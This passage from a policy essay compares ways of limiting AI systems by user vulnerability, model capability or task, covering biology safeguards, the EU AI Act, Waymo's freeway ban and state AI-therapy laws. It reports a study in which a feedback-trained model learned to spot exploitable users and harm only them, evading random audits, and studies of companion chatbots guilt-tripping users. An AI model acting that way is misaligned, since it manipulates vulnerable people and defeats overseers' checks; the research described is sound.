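The company concluded from these mixed results that the model may have crossed the threshold, and it chose to act as if it had. This affects users mainly through classifiers, programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous help. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and protects the model's weights against theft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that in the company's own apps, a blocked request went to a less capable model and the user got a notice saying so.

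So the restriction depends on a judgement informed by the score, and that judgement can depart from the threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but applied wider biology restrictions anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next version didn't cross CB-2 either, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle the matter, so its threshold is less clear than an age limit of 18, whatever the other faults of an age limit.

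Blocking also burdens people who intend no harm. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many innocent requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company continued to block work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

### Capability rules sort people as well

A rule about capability avoids classifying most users. But some researchers need the abilities that the safeguards block, so somebody has to decide which researchers get them.

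Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and have the same price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. On most tasks Mythos offers little advantage. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that it scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research, against 74.6% for Fable. The difference matters to people whose daily work triggers Fable's classifiers.

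Anthropic looks for trustworthiness in these applicants. In an October 2024 plan that remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it proposed to judge partners by "their overall trustworthiness" and by how beneficial their use would be. Its current programme for security professionals has three tiers of access. Enterprise customers can apply for any tier, while independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* and *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Applicants supply details for an identity check, describe their security work and attest to the security controls that the tier requires. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

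An age limit restricts people who might be harmed, while trusted access lifts restrictions for people who seem unlikely to cause harm. Both require an operator to classify individuals, and the operator will get some of them wrong. Trusted access may keep a gifted researcher with no employer in the lower tier while admitting a dishonest employee of a vetted company. But it avoids most of the stigma that can come with person triggers, because everyone starts out restricted and using the ordinary version doesn't mark anyone as incompetent or dangerous.

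Even measured capability depends on who is using the system. CB-1 refers to a user with basic technical training, and a model that barely helps a professional virologist might help a student a great deal. When Anthropic had people probe Mythos 5.1 for dangerous help, those who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried the mistakes forward. The risk from the invented payment agent also depended on how many errors its user caught. In the weapons tests, though, a user who misses the errors poses less risk to other people.

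### The weak chatbot and the child

A chatbot can harm a child without being powerful. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned people's typed sentences back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily they confided in it. A companion chatbot running on a model several years old is far more convincing than ELIZA, yet may still be well below any capability threshold. If a 13-year-old confides in it every night and it encourages her to stop eating, a limit that applies only above such a threshold won't protect her. Connecticut's test of what a chatbot "is capable of" might cover her, but only because it concerns particular harmful conversations.

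SB 53 would probably not cover her case even if the model were new. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that contributed to sixty deaths in sixty unconnected conversations would presumably not meet that definition.

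More capable models aren't reliably better with vulnerable users. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained, but also reported that some of its responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. The company largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its own Claude app. That weakens the argument that one rule set by the developer covers every later use, because a company that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own instructions.

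Supporters of capability triggers can accept all this and reply that the two triggers address different harms, so a legislature can have both. Anthropic takes this position in its policy, noting that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important and that it handles others elsewhere. A companion chatbot can have classifiers against weapons research and also be barred from starting conversations with minors. One limit can even loosen while the other tightens, without conflict. As the payment agent improves, there may be less reason to stop the man with dementia from using it unsupervised but more reason to stop a criminal from using it to break into banks.

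### What remains in dispute

Even when both sides accept that the triggers can coexist, they disagree about how to treat systems below the threshold. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that nearly all regulatory attention should go to abilities that create new kinds of threat. He would leave what he calls "boring AI", including tutors and software that schedules medical appointments, to existing law on consumer protection, discrimination and, to a lesser extent, privacy. He argues that extra rules would most burden small firms, which often make the tools that underserved communities need.

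His point about small firms is serious, but much of the existing law he relies on works best when someone notices a harm and complains. The man with dementia may not notice that a payment has gone missing, and a child attached to a chatbot is unlikely to report it. Existing law is therefore weakest for the people person triggers are meant to protect. That is a good reason to make companies look for these harms before anyone complains, though not necessarily to ban the product.

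Frazier's distinction between new and familiar threats is also hard to maintain. He counts AI's ability to detect signs of depression in someone's writing as a new threat to privacy, though he admits that reasonable people might disagree. A chatbot that can detect when a 13-year-old is lonely and time its messages to her relies on much the same ability, so it is difficult to see why that threat would be familiar if the first is new.

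The remaining disagreement is largely about probabilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses an AI system to cause an epidemic that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, compared with the sixty in the invented chatbot case. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected toll is one death a year. Two people who disagree only about that probability could set opposite priorities. Coroners' findings and complaints can gradually show how many people chatbots harm. The virology tests show what a model could help someone do, but not how many people will try.

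## The case for setting limits by the task

Governments have more than a century of records on how people drive badly, and they know a good deal about how therapists harm patients and how employers discriminate. By contrast, nobody can count in advance how many people will try to misuse a powerful model. Supporters of task triggers argue that when software takes over a familiar job, the law should start from the known hazards of that job.

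### Familiar jobs, familiar hazards

Driving, therapy and hiring already have rules. A driver needs a licence, a psychologist needs training, and an employer who rejects candidates because of their race can be sued. An authority that already oversees a job has inspectors, complaint records and some idea of what competent work looks like, and it doesn't have to predict what the next model will be able to do.

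Outsiders can also often see what task an AI is doing. A police officer can tell that a car has entered a closed lane without knowing what software it runs or who is in the back seat. Because a limit set by the task applies to everyone, nobody has to prove their age or disclose an illness.

A law could require a second person to approve every payment by the invented payment agent, whoever owns the account. Because the rule applies to everyone, it would protect the man with dementia without his having to tell the company about his diagnosis. On the earlier figures, his daughter's approval cuts his expected harm from 3.0 units a month to 0.5. The forty-year-old woman's expected harm is only 0.2. If approval removed all of hers, but the delay did 0.3 units of harm to every user, she would end up 0.1 units worse off and he would end up 2.2 better off. The rule would then do more good than harm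 only if more than one user in 23 resembled him.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, sums up the stated principle of the EU's AI Act as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". Apart from its bans, the Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes software that marks exams, filters job applications, decides who is eligible for benefits or sorts emergency calls. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The EU regulates AI for driving mostly under separate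 vehicle laws.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data and keep records. They must also design the system so that a person can understand and override its output, and can stop the system. That requirement limits autonomy directly, and it applies whether the job applicant is 19 or 60.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days before the first deadline, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards for companies were late. This somewhat weakens the argument from familiar hazards, because regulators know how employers discriminate but still lack an agreed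 way to test whether a hiring program does. Until the duties start, applicants must rely mainly on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

### California's freeway order

A limit can apply to something much narrower than driving as a whole. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to stop driverless operations on the state's freeways. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

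In the two incidents that the DMV cited, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November, and another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents occurred on 18 May, and that the DMV's earlier restrictions and Waymo's fixes did not prevent the new ones. Waymo said that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

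The DMV's stated reasons for the order do not depend on who is in the car. The order bars robotaxis from freeways whether they carry a child, a healthy adult or no one, and it still lets them carry any passenger on city streets. It mainly protects road crews and police officers, who never agreed to share a lane with driverless cars.

California had prepared for limits of this kind. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the agency could restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather. The regulations also require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to carry the public. Each stage must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary-sized vehicles, so a company gains autonomy by producing evidence about the task.

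The DMV will keep the order in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, and has given no timetable. Waymo has also suspended driverless freeway rides in other states, but Potter reports that it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported a recall on 21 November. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles and followed 11 entries into closed lanes, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). On 28 November Waymo still had no final fix, and its cars remained off the freeways.

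This case suits a task limit unusually well because people on the road could see and film the failure, and the DMV already controlled the permit and could prohibit one kind of driving while allowing the rest.

### What Illinois, Nevada and Utah forbid

Therapy takes place in private and is harder to define. Three US states passed laws about AI and mental health in 2025, and the laws differ more than the common label "AI therapy ban" suggests.

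Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. They may let it produce treatment plans only if they review and approve them. They can use it for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they need the client's written consent if it helps with a session they record or transcribe.

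The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) restricts both what companies claim about their AI and what they design it to do. A company may not say or imply that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or call it a therapist. A company also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a human did it. Licensed providers may not use AI to provide care directly to patients, but they may use it for administrative work. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of their counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

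Utah permits AI therapy and regulates the business around it. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or, with a few exceptions, sharing users' health information or messages. Suppliers may not put unlabelled advertisements in a conversation, or use what someone writes to target advertisements for anything except the chatbot itself. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask.

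| Use of AI | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold as an AI therapist, with no clinician | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, with disclosure and limits on data and advertising |
| General chatbot, never promoted for mental health, that discusses a user's panic attacks | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed; the limits apply if a reasonable person would believe it can help manage the condition |
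| Therapist who has AI draft a treatment plan, then reviews and approves it | Apparently allowed | Probably forbidden | Outside the chatbot law |
| Maximum fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 for companies; professional discipline for providers | $2,500 |

Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have since passed similar laws, bringing the total to at least eight, according to Tobey and colleagues. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that Maine now treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, and that Rhode Island's law, which is similar to Illinois's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Tennessee's narrower law applies to AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. Vermont's law exempts studies that a review board has approved, according to DHInsights.

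### A chatbot has no fixed job

A general chatbot may discuss panic attacks, fractions and train times in one evening. It has no single task, as a robotaxi does, so a legislature needs another way to decide when it is doing therapy. Tennessee looks at how the product presents itself. Nevada adds how the company programmed it, and Utah adds what a reasonable person would believe. Illinois defines therapy to include any service that improves someone's mental health, but exempts public self-help material that does not "purport" to be therapy. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as such material.

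A company might therefore escape some of these limits by renaming its "AI therapist" a "companion for hard days" and leaving the software almost unchanged. Rules about description still do some good, because a person who believes she already has a qualified therapist may stop looking for one. But they can also favour the less carefully made product. Nevada's ban covers a therapy tool designed with clinicians and thoroughly tested, but probably not a general chatbot that nobody designed for therapy.

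A law could instead apply whenever a conversation becomes therapy, whatever the product is called. The company would then have to monitor private conversations and judge when someone was seeking treatment. This would give it information about the user's mental health, so the law would lose one of the main advantages of setting limits by the task, which is that nobody has to reveal a condition.

The AI Act has a similar difficulty with hiring. Whether a system falls on its list depends on the purpose the provider intends, as shown by the provider's instructions and marketing. A manager who uses a general chatbot to rank applicants has given it a new purpose, and under Article 25 the employer may take on the provider's duties. The Act therefore covers this use, but a regulator would have to find out about it to enforce those duties.

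### When a task stands in for a group

Legislators chose many of the tasks with particular people in mind, even though task limits are supposed to ignore who is affected. The AI Act explains that it lists decisions about public benefits because claimants typically depend on those benefits and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. It describes migrants and asylum seekers in much the same way.

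The therapy laws have similar origins. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that its purpose is to protect people who seek mental health services from psychological harm, including suicide. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement that the Illinois law will "protect vulnerable children", although the law has no age limit. Nevada's rule for schools limits AI by task, but nearly everyone it protects is a child.

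One way to tell whether a task is a stand-in for vulnerability is to keep the computation the same and change the people affected. Deciding which hotel guests get a free upgrade can be technically much like deciding which families get housing assistance, but the AI Act lists only housing assistance, because the families may have nowhere else to go. With freeway driving, the DMV would have much the same reason to act whoever the workers were, because a car that enters a closed lane can kill anyone standing there.

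Limits set by task still depend on a judgement about who is vulnerable, but the legislature makes that judgement once, in the statute, so that operators don't have to make it for each user. This protects privacy and reduces stigma but makes the limit less accurate. The rules on marking cover a confident 45-year-old at a vocational college as well as a 13-year-old at school, but they don't protect a widower who has come to depend on a shopping assistant for company.

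The AI Act partly corrects for this. Once a system is on the list, Article 9 requires its provider to consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The task triggers the duty, and the people affected help determine what the provider must do. No comparable duty protects vulnerable people affected by a task that isn't on the list.

### Counting harms and weighing benefits

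The legal scholar Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, treats the EU's approach as risk regulation, which is meant to reduce harm in advance rather than rely on injured people to sue. She argues that it works best on problems that regulators can quantify. Entries into closed lanes are easier to count than the effect of unfair marks on a pupil's confidence. Kaminski warns that risk regulation tends to hide harms like the pupil's, along with the marginalised people who often suffer them. Her warning is a difficulty for a list that includes schools and benefits offices partly to protect those people.

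Kaminski also argues that risk regulation can make policy choices look like technical ones. For example, a standard for benefits software might set an acceptable error rate, but deciding how many eligible families the state may wrongly turn away is a political choice. Regulators who take this approach also usually assume that people will use the technology once it has been fixed. The AI Act's high-risk duties rest on that assumption, but Illinois's ban on unsupervised AI therapy does not.

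Risk regulation also doesn't usually compensate anyone. In Illinois and Nevada, civil penalties under the therapy laws go to the state. Utah is a partial exception because a court there can order a supplier to give up money it received and pass it to an injured consumer.

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but thinks parts of the AI Act fall short of it, because the Act doesn't weigh risks against benefits, relies on little empirical evidence and fixes its categories in advance. An industry body, CCIA Europe, supported his research, and requiring more evidence before a use is listed would probably suit its members. His point about benefits is still a good one, and it also applies to bans on AI therapy. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the state could be denying residents a safe and effective treatment too early. The ban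 applies equally to people who can see a therapist next week, who lose little from it, and to people with a six-month wait, who may lose much more if the treatment works.

The AI Act's categories are less rigid than Ebers's criticism might suggest. A provider can exempt a listed system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural step, unless the system profiles people. Adding uses to the list is harder, because the Commission can do so only within the eight existing areas, and an ordinary text-based companion chatbot fits none of them. The Commission could not list such chatbots without new legislation, even if there were strong evidence that they harm lonely people.

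## The case against sorting people by vulnerability

A lonely widower who has grown attached to a chatbot falls outside most of the limits described so far. He is over 18, the chatbot may run on a weak model, and the AI Act does not list companionship among its high-risk uses. Critics of sorting think a law that picks out some people for protection will always leave gaps like this. Some of them would give everyone the same protection, while others would leave most of the choice to families and individuals.

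### Fineman's universal vulnerability

The legal theorist Martha Fineman argued in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) that vulnerability is universal and constant. Every human body can age, fall ill or suffer injury, and everyone depends on other people and on institutions throughout life. In *What Vulnerability Theory Is and Is Not*, she concludes that nobody is more or less vulnerable than anyone else, and she makes no exception for children. In her view, people differ in resilience, the ability to adapt and recover. They are not born with it but acquire it through families, schools, employers and health systems. Because law shapes all of these, she holds the state responsible for whether they work justly.

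Fineman's objection to lists of vulnerable groups is partly practical. *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility* (Fineman, 2021) describes how official concern during the Covid-19 pandemic spread from older people to those with underlying conditions and then to racial and ethnic minorities, until the list covered nearly the whole population. Anyone left off might feel free to ignore the advice on masks and distancing. A law that protects only minors from a manipulative chatbot could similarly lead adults to believe, wrongly, that they are safe.

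This dispute is partly about words. Low resilience, in Fineman's sense, is close to what most people mean by vulnerability, so a legislature could adopt her vocabulary and still set an age limit. She also accepts that particular harms can justify particular remedies. But under her theory, the legislature would focus on the company's power over all its users rather than on the 13-year-old's weaknesses.

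Treating everyone as vulnerable gives less help with priorities. Kohn (2014), in *Vulnerability Theory and the Role of Government*, examined the theory through policy on old age and found that it tends to promote undue paternalism and does not indicate how to divide resources among vulnerable people. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them first. Rogers and colleagues describe a similar complaint in research ethics, that the label "vulnerable" means almost nothing once it covers nearly everyone. But they also think that starting from what people share makes dependence less humiliating, because everyone admits to it.

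### Weaknesses that a system finds or creates

In *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, Galli and Novelli (2024) argue that people are vulnerable to some degree in every interaction with an AI system, and that the degree depends on the system's purpose, where people use it, how autonomous it is, how it communicates and what it looks like. For example, a therapy chatbot can lead people to depend on it emotionally, and a device in the home can become more intimate than one in an office. They note that the AI Act's duties do not seem to increase directly with a system's autonomy.

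They also cite marketing research in which telling customers beforehand that they would be talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. The result suggests that a humanlike manner can influence people who belong to no protected group, though it may only show that customers dislike buying from machines.

Galli and Novelli would apply their idea through Article 5(1)(b), the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, by counting a person's interaction with an AI system as a "specific social or economic situation". The adult in crisis who receives a chatbot's unprompted message would then qualify without proving a disability or a debt, and so would the healthy adult. The ban's conditions on distorted behaviour and harm would still apply to both. The European Commission's later guidance leaves out loneliness, which suggests a narrower reading. A court may well prefer the Commission's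 reading, because the word "specific" would mean little if it covered every user.

In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (SCRIPTed, 2023), the legal scholar Tegan Cohen treats manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. A human manipulator must know the target personally or rely on biases that most people share. A system with enough data can learn that a particular man chooses badly when he is tired, wait until he is, and adjust its approach to his reactions. It can also cause a lapse of attention and then exploit it. Cohen illustrates the risk with a Facebook pitch document, leaked in 2017, that promoted the company's ability to infer when young users felt stressed or anxious. Facebook denied targeting them on that basis.

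Cohen was criticising the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which protected only groups defined by age or disability. The final text adds social and economic situations, protects individuals as well as groups, and covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. These changes address some of her criticism, but a healthy, solvent adult still falls outside Article 5(1)(b).

An experiment with a small language model supports her view that a system can find weaknesses by itself. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training a model on the approval of simulated users, some of them in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of the users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and behaved harmfully only with them.

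### Regulating the design

If a system can find a weakness in anyone, it makes sense to regulate the manipulation regardless of the user's age. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) shows how an inspector might check for it. The researchers had a GPT model chat with companion apps as if it were a person. After four replies from the app, they sent a goodbye and recorded the response. They collected 1,200 responses this way and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, such as ignoring the goodbye or implying that the user's departure hurt the chatbot. A law could forbid these tactics for everyone, and an inspector could repeat the test without learning any real user's age.

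Developers appear to have a lot of control over how often their models manipulate users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a study of manipulation aimed at vulnerable users, measured how often 15 models pushed the user under five test conditions. The rate for GPT-6.1-sol never exceeded 2.1%, while Gemini-3-Flash reached 95.3%. The older GPT-4.1-mini reached 80.2%, so a developer's later models can do far better than its earlier ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether those tactics change what people believe or do. A ban on tactics needs only the first measurement, but a ban that depends on harm needs both.

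Cohen would restrict AI meant to change people's behaviour by using weaknesses inferred from their data. She would exempt tools that people choose for their own ends. A man who wants to drink less could agree to an app that nudges him, as long as it explained its techniques and used his data for nothing else. She warns that a badly drawn ban could stifle useful research, make small firms too cautious and disempower the people it is supposed to protect.

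Even if a rule treats all users alike, the people testing a model's compliance need to pay attention to differences between users. In the experiment where 2% of users were exploitable, an auditor who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of meeting no exploitable ones, and would then see a well-behaved model. The auditor would have to imitate vulnerable people deliberately to catch the problem. This is still sorting, but the users in these tests are invented, so nobody has to disclose a diagnosis.

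### What one rule for everyone costs

Few people would object to banning chatbots from making users feel guilty for leaving. Whether to ban unprompted messages is a harder question, because some adults like them. Suppose a chatbot that sends such messages has 900 adult users, who each gain 1 unit of benefit a month from them, and 100 child users, who each lose 5. A regulator that must choose one rule for everybody and goes by the total will allow the messages, because the adults' gain of 900 exceeds the children's loss of 500, but the children will be worse off. If each child loses 10 units instead, the children's loss rises to 1,000, so the regulator will ban the messages and the adults will lose their 900 units of benefit.

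With these invented numbers, a rule that separated children from adults would do better in both cases, ignoring its mistakes and the privacy adults lose in age checks. Universal rules are therefore most attractive for features with little legitimate value to anyone. Where a feature helps some users and harms others, a common rule either takes something useful from adults or is too weak for children. A company can also give all its users the protections meant for children, as Adam's Law on chatbots allows, but few are likely to if adults leave for a competitor.

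### Leaving the choice to families

The opposite objection to sorting is that governments know too little about individual children to decide for them. Ambrose (2026) makes this argument in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and thinks many repeat mistakes from social media regulation. Ambrose argues that a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another, and that parents can judge this better than governments can. Ambrose also argues that a ban would leave some young people with nobody to talk to at night, and that many others would get around it.

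ITIF proposes a "child flag" as an alternative to universal age verification. A parent who sets up a phone could mark the user as a child, and the operating system would pass that signal to apps and websites. Those with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block the child from that content. Ambrose also wants parental controls over time limits, rewards and flattery; clear labels on paid content; and referrals to crisis services when a child talks about suicide.

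The child flag is a person trigger because it sorts users by age, but the parent does the sorting instead of the company, and nobody has to upload an identity document. ITIF's real objection is to compulsory sorting by governments and companies.

Ambrose is less convincing on flattery. The report cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and treats this as a reason to let users have them. But that preference is a poor guide to what is good for users. The same kind of feedback taught the model in the 2024 experiment to harm the 2% of users who rewarded it.

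### Children's rights and disabled adults' objections

Leaving restrictions to families can hide a conflict between parent and child. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives rights to the child herself. Article 13 protects her freedom to seek and receive information, and Article 17 protects her access to material from a variety of sources. Article 12 gives her the right to express her views on matters that affect her, and requires adults to give those views weight according to her age and maturity. A government that followed Article 12 would consult teenagers before restricting companion chatbots.

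The convention also requires states to protect children from harm, so it doesn't rule out limits, but it makes a blanket ban harder to defend when a narrower measure would work. Under Article 5, parents' guidance should fit the child's evolving capacities, which implies less control at 17 than at 13. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and ITIF relies on the First Amendment instead. Ambrose shares the concern about older teenagers, who may ask a chatbot about their sexuality or health because they feel unsafe asking at home. The report therefore opposes requiring companies to collect logs of these conversations for parents.

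Disabled adults have long objected to being protected by exclusion. In 1972 Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, defended what he called "the dignity of risk". He meant that a person kept from every ordinary risk is also kept from much of ordinary life. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to support them in using it. *Disability and Vulnerability* likewise challenges the law's division of people into those who have capacity and those who don't.

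This objection is especially strong for autonomous AI. A woman who cannot use her hands may gain more than most people from an agent that makes bookings and payments without asking her to confirm each step. If the law required a relative to approve its actions because she is disabled, she would lose much of the independence the agent had given her.

Older people have similar grounds for complaint. Kohn argues in *Outliving Civil Rights* that US state laws against elder abuse significantly burden older adults' constitutional rights, including their rights to privacy and consensual sexual relations. While he still understands his payment agent, the man with early dementia could choose who should check its payments and above what amount. That respects his judgement more than a rule triggered by his diagnosis. But it doesn't settle what should happen if he later wants to cancel the checks and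 no longer understands why he chose them.

### Where parental control fails

Parental controls protect a child only if a parent sets them up and they work. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* recounts a lawsuit in which the parents of an autistic Texas teenager had banned social media and set Apple's controls to block any app rated above 12+. According to the lawsuit, the parents were attentive, but the controls relied on the App Store's age ratings. The App Store rated the companion app Character.AI 12+, so their son could download it at 15.

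Children with inattentive parents are worse off, and high overall use of parental controls could conceal this. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 children are at serious risk from a chatbot, and parents turn on the controls for only 35 of them but for 765 of the other 900. A company could then truthfully report that 80% of children are covered, although 65% of those at serious risk are not. Some parents are themselves the danger, and Ambrose concedes that monitoring carries serious risks for children whose parents do not have their best interests in mind.

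The CHATBOT Act, a bill before the US Senate, uses defaults to address part of this problem. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), a teenager's account that is not linked to a family account would stay on the most protective settings. But the bill requires verifiable parental consent before a minor can open an account, so a teenager with an absent or abusive parent might get no access. The digital-rights group EFF objects that the bill would impose one federal system of parental monitoring and take the decision away from families. Yet a child whose parents do nothing needs a default set by someone else, and a default for teenagers brings back sorting by age.

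### The facts in dispute

People who would set limits by person, by capability or by task disagree with each other, and with the critics of sorting, partly about values. But they also make different assumptions about these factual questions:

1. **Does the same medical device carry different risks for different patients?** If the differences persist as devices improve, the case for person triggers is stronger. If they mostly disappear, a general standard of performance may be enough.
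2. **Are children safer with driverless vehicles or without them?** Keeping children out of such cars helps them only if the alternative is safer, and it does nothing for a child on the pavement.
3. **Do AI companions harm children through features that also harm adults?** If so, changing the product could protect both. If the harm depends mainly on age, excluding children or giving them a different version has more to recommend it.
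4. **Does being unable to leave a system predict harm better than age or illness does?** A healthy adult in prison might then need more protection than a child who can close an app.
5. **How accurately can a rule identify the people it is meant to protect?** Frequent mistakes would favour limits on tasks or designs, especially if a person's vulnerability lasts only a few weeks.
6. **Can anyone enforce the limit before harm occurs?** A well-aimed rule may protect fewer people than a cruder one if users can easily get around it.

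## Do medical devices show that risk depends on the patient?

Medical devices have the longest record on the first question, whether the same product carries different risks for different people. Researchers have tested some automated devices separately in adults, schoolchildren and toddlers, which allows comparison between age groups.

### The indication for use

An indication for use is the condition and group of patients for which a regulator has authorised a device. The US FDA judges a company's evidence against that indication. Evidence that an insulin pump is safe for teenagers with type 1 diabetes supports selling it for teenagers, but the company normally has to go back to the FDA to add toddlers to the indication.

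The FDA doesn't always require a full trial in the new group. Under guidance it issued in 2016, a company can use adult evidence for children if the disease and the response to the device are similar enough in both groups, and if the adult data are good enough. The adult results may then replace a trial in children or reduce its size. For devices, US law counts everyone aged 21 or under as a paediatric patient, so many "adult" devices are labelled for people aged 22 and over. That age limit reflects the legal definition more than any physical change at 22.

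The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, also wants manufacturers to specify which patients their software is for. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (IMDRF, 2025) lists the intended patient population among seven elements of an intended-use statement and calls it an "important boundary". The population can be defined by several traits at once, such as sex, age range and risk of a particular disease. The document treats the software's degree of autonomy as a separate feature, so a manufacturer would describe both the patients and how far the software acts alone.

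### Fragile patients in the risk ranking

An earlier IMDRF framework, *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), does include patients' fragility in its risk ranking. It sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV, based on how much the software's output influences care and how grave the patient's situation is. One criterion for a "critical" situation is that the "target population is fragile with respect to the disease or condition", as in paediatrics. A "serious" situation, one level down, requires a population that is not fragile.

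On a strict reading, fragility alone raises the category by one step:

| What the software's output does | Serious condition, patients not fragile | Same condition, patients fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IV |
| Guides the next step in care | II | III |
| Informs only | I | II |

The framework's examples don't all fit this reading. Software that diagnoses meningitis in children is in category IV, partly because the children are fragile. But software that monitors elderly patients with several chronic illnesses and alerts their carers to signs of infection is in category I. If those patients count as fragile, it should be in category II. The framework also leaves unclear whether a situation must have every listed feature to count as critical.

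The words "with respect to the disease" make fragility relative to the disease, much as Goodin made vulnerability relative to a particular harm. The same child may be fragile with meningitis but not with a mild squint. The framework also moves software up to "critical" if lay people use it in a serious situation without specialist support, presumably because they are less likely to catch its mistakes.

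The framework does not bind regulators, and it excludes software that drives a hardware device. It therefore covers an app that calculates a mealtime insulin dose, which it puts in category II, but not a pump that delivers insulin by itself.

### Insulin dosing, from teenagers to toddlers

In the 2025 IMDRF document's terms, an automated insulin system is closest to "supervised", because the user doesn't approve each dose but can intervene or stop the device. When the patient is a toddler, the supervisor is a parent, who is asleep for much of the time the system is working.

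The first such system in the United States was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved on 28 September 2016 for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Approves First Automated Insulin Delivery Device*). The FDA relied on a trial of 123 people, who spent two weeks with the automation off and then three months with it on. None had a severe low, a fall in blood sugar that leaves a person needing someone else's help. The trial had no separate comparison group, so it couldn't show how many severe lows the same people would have had without the automation.

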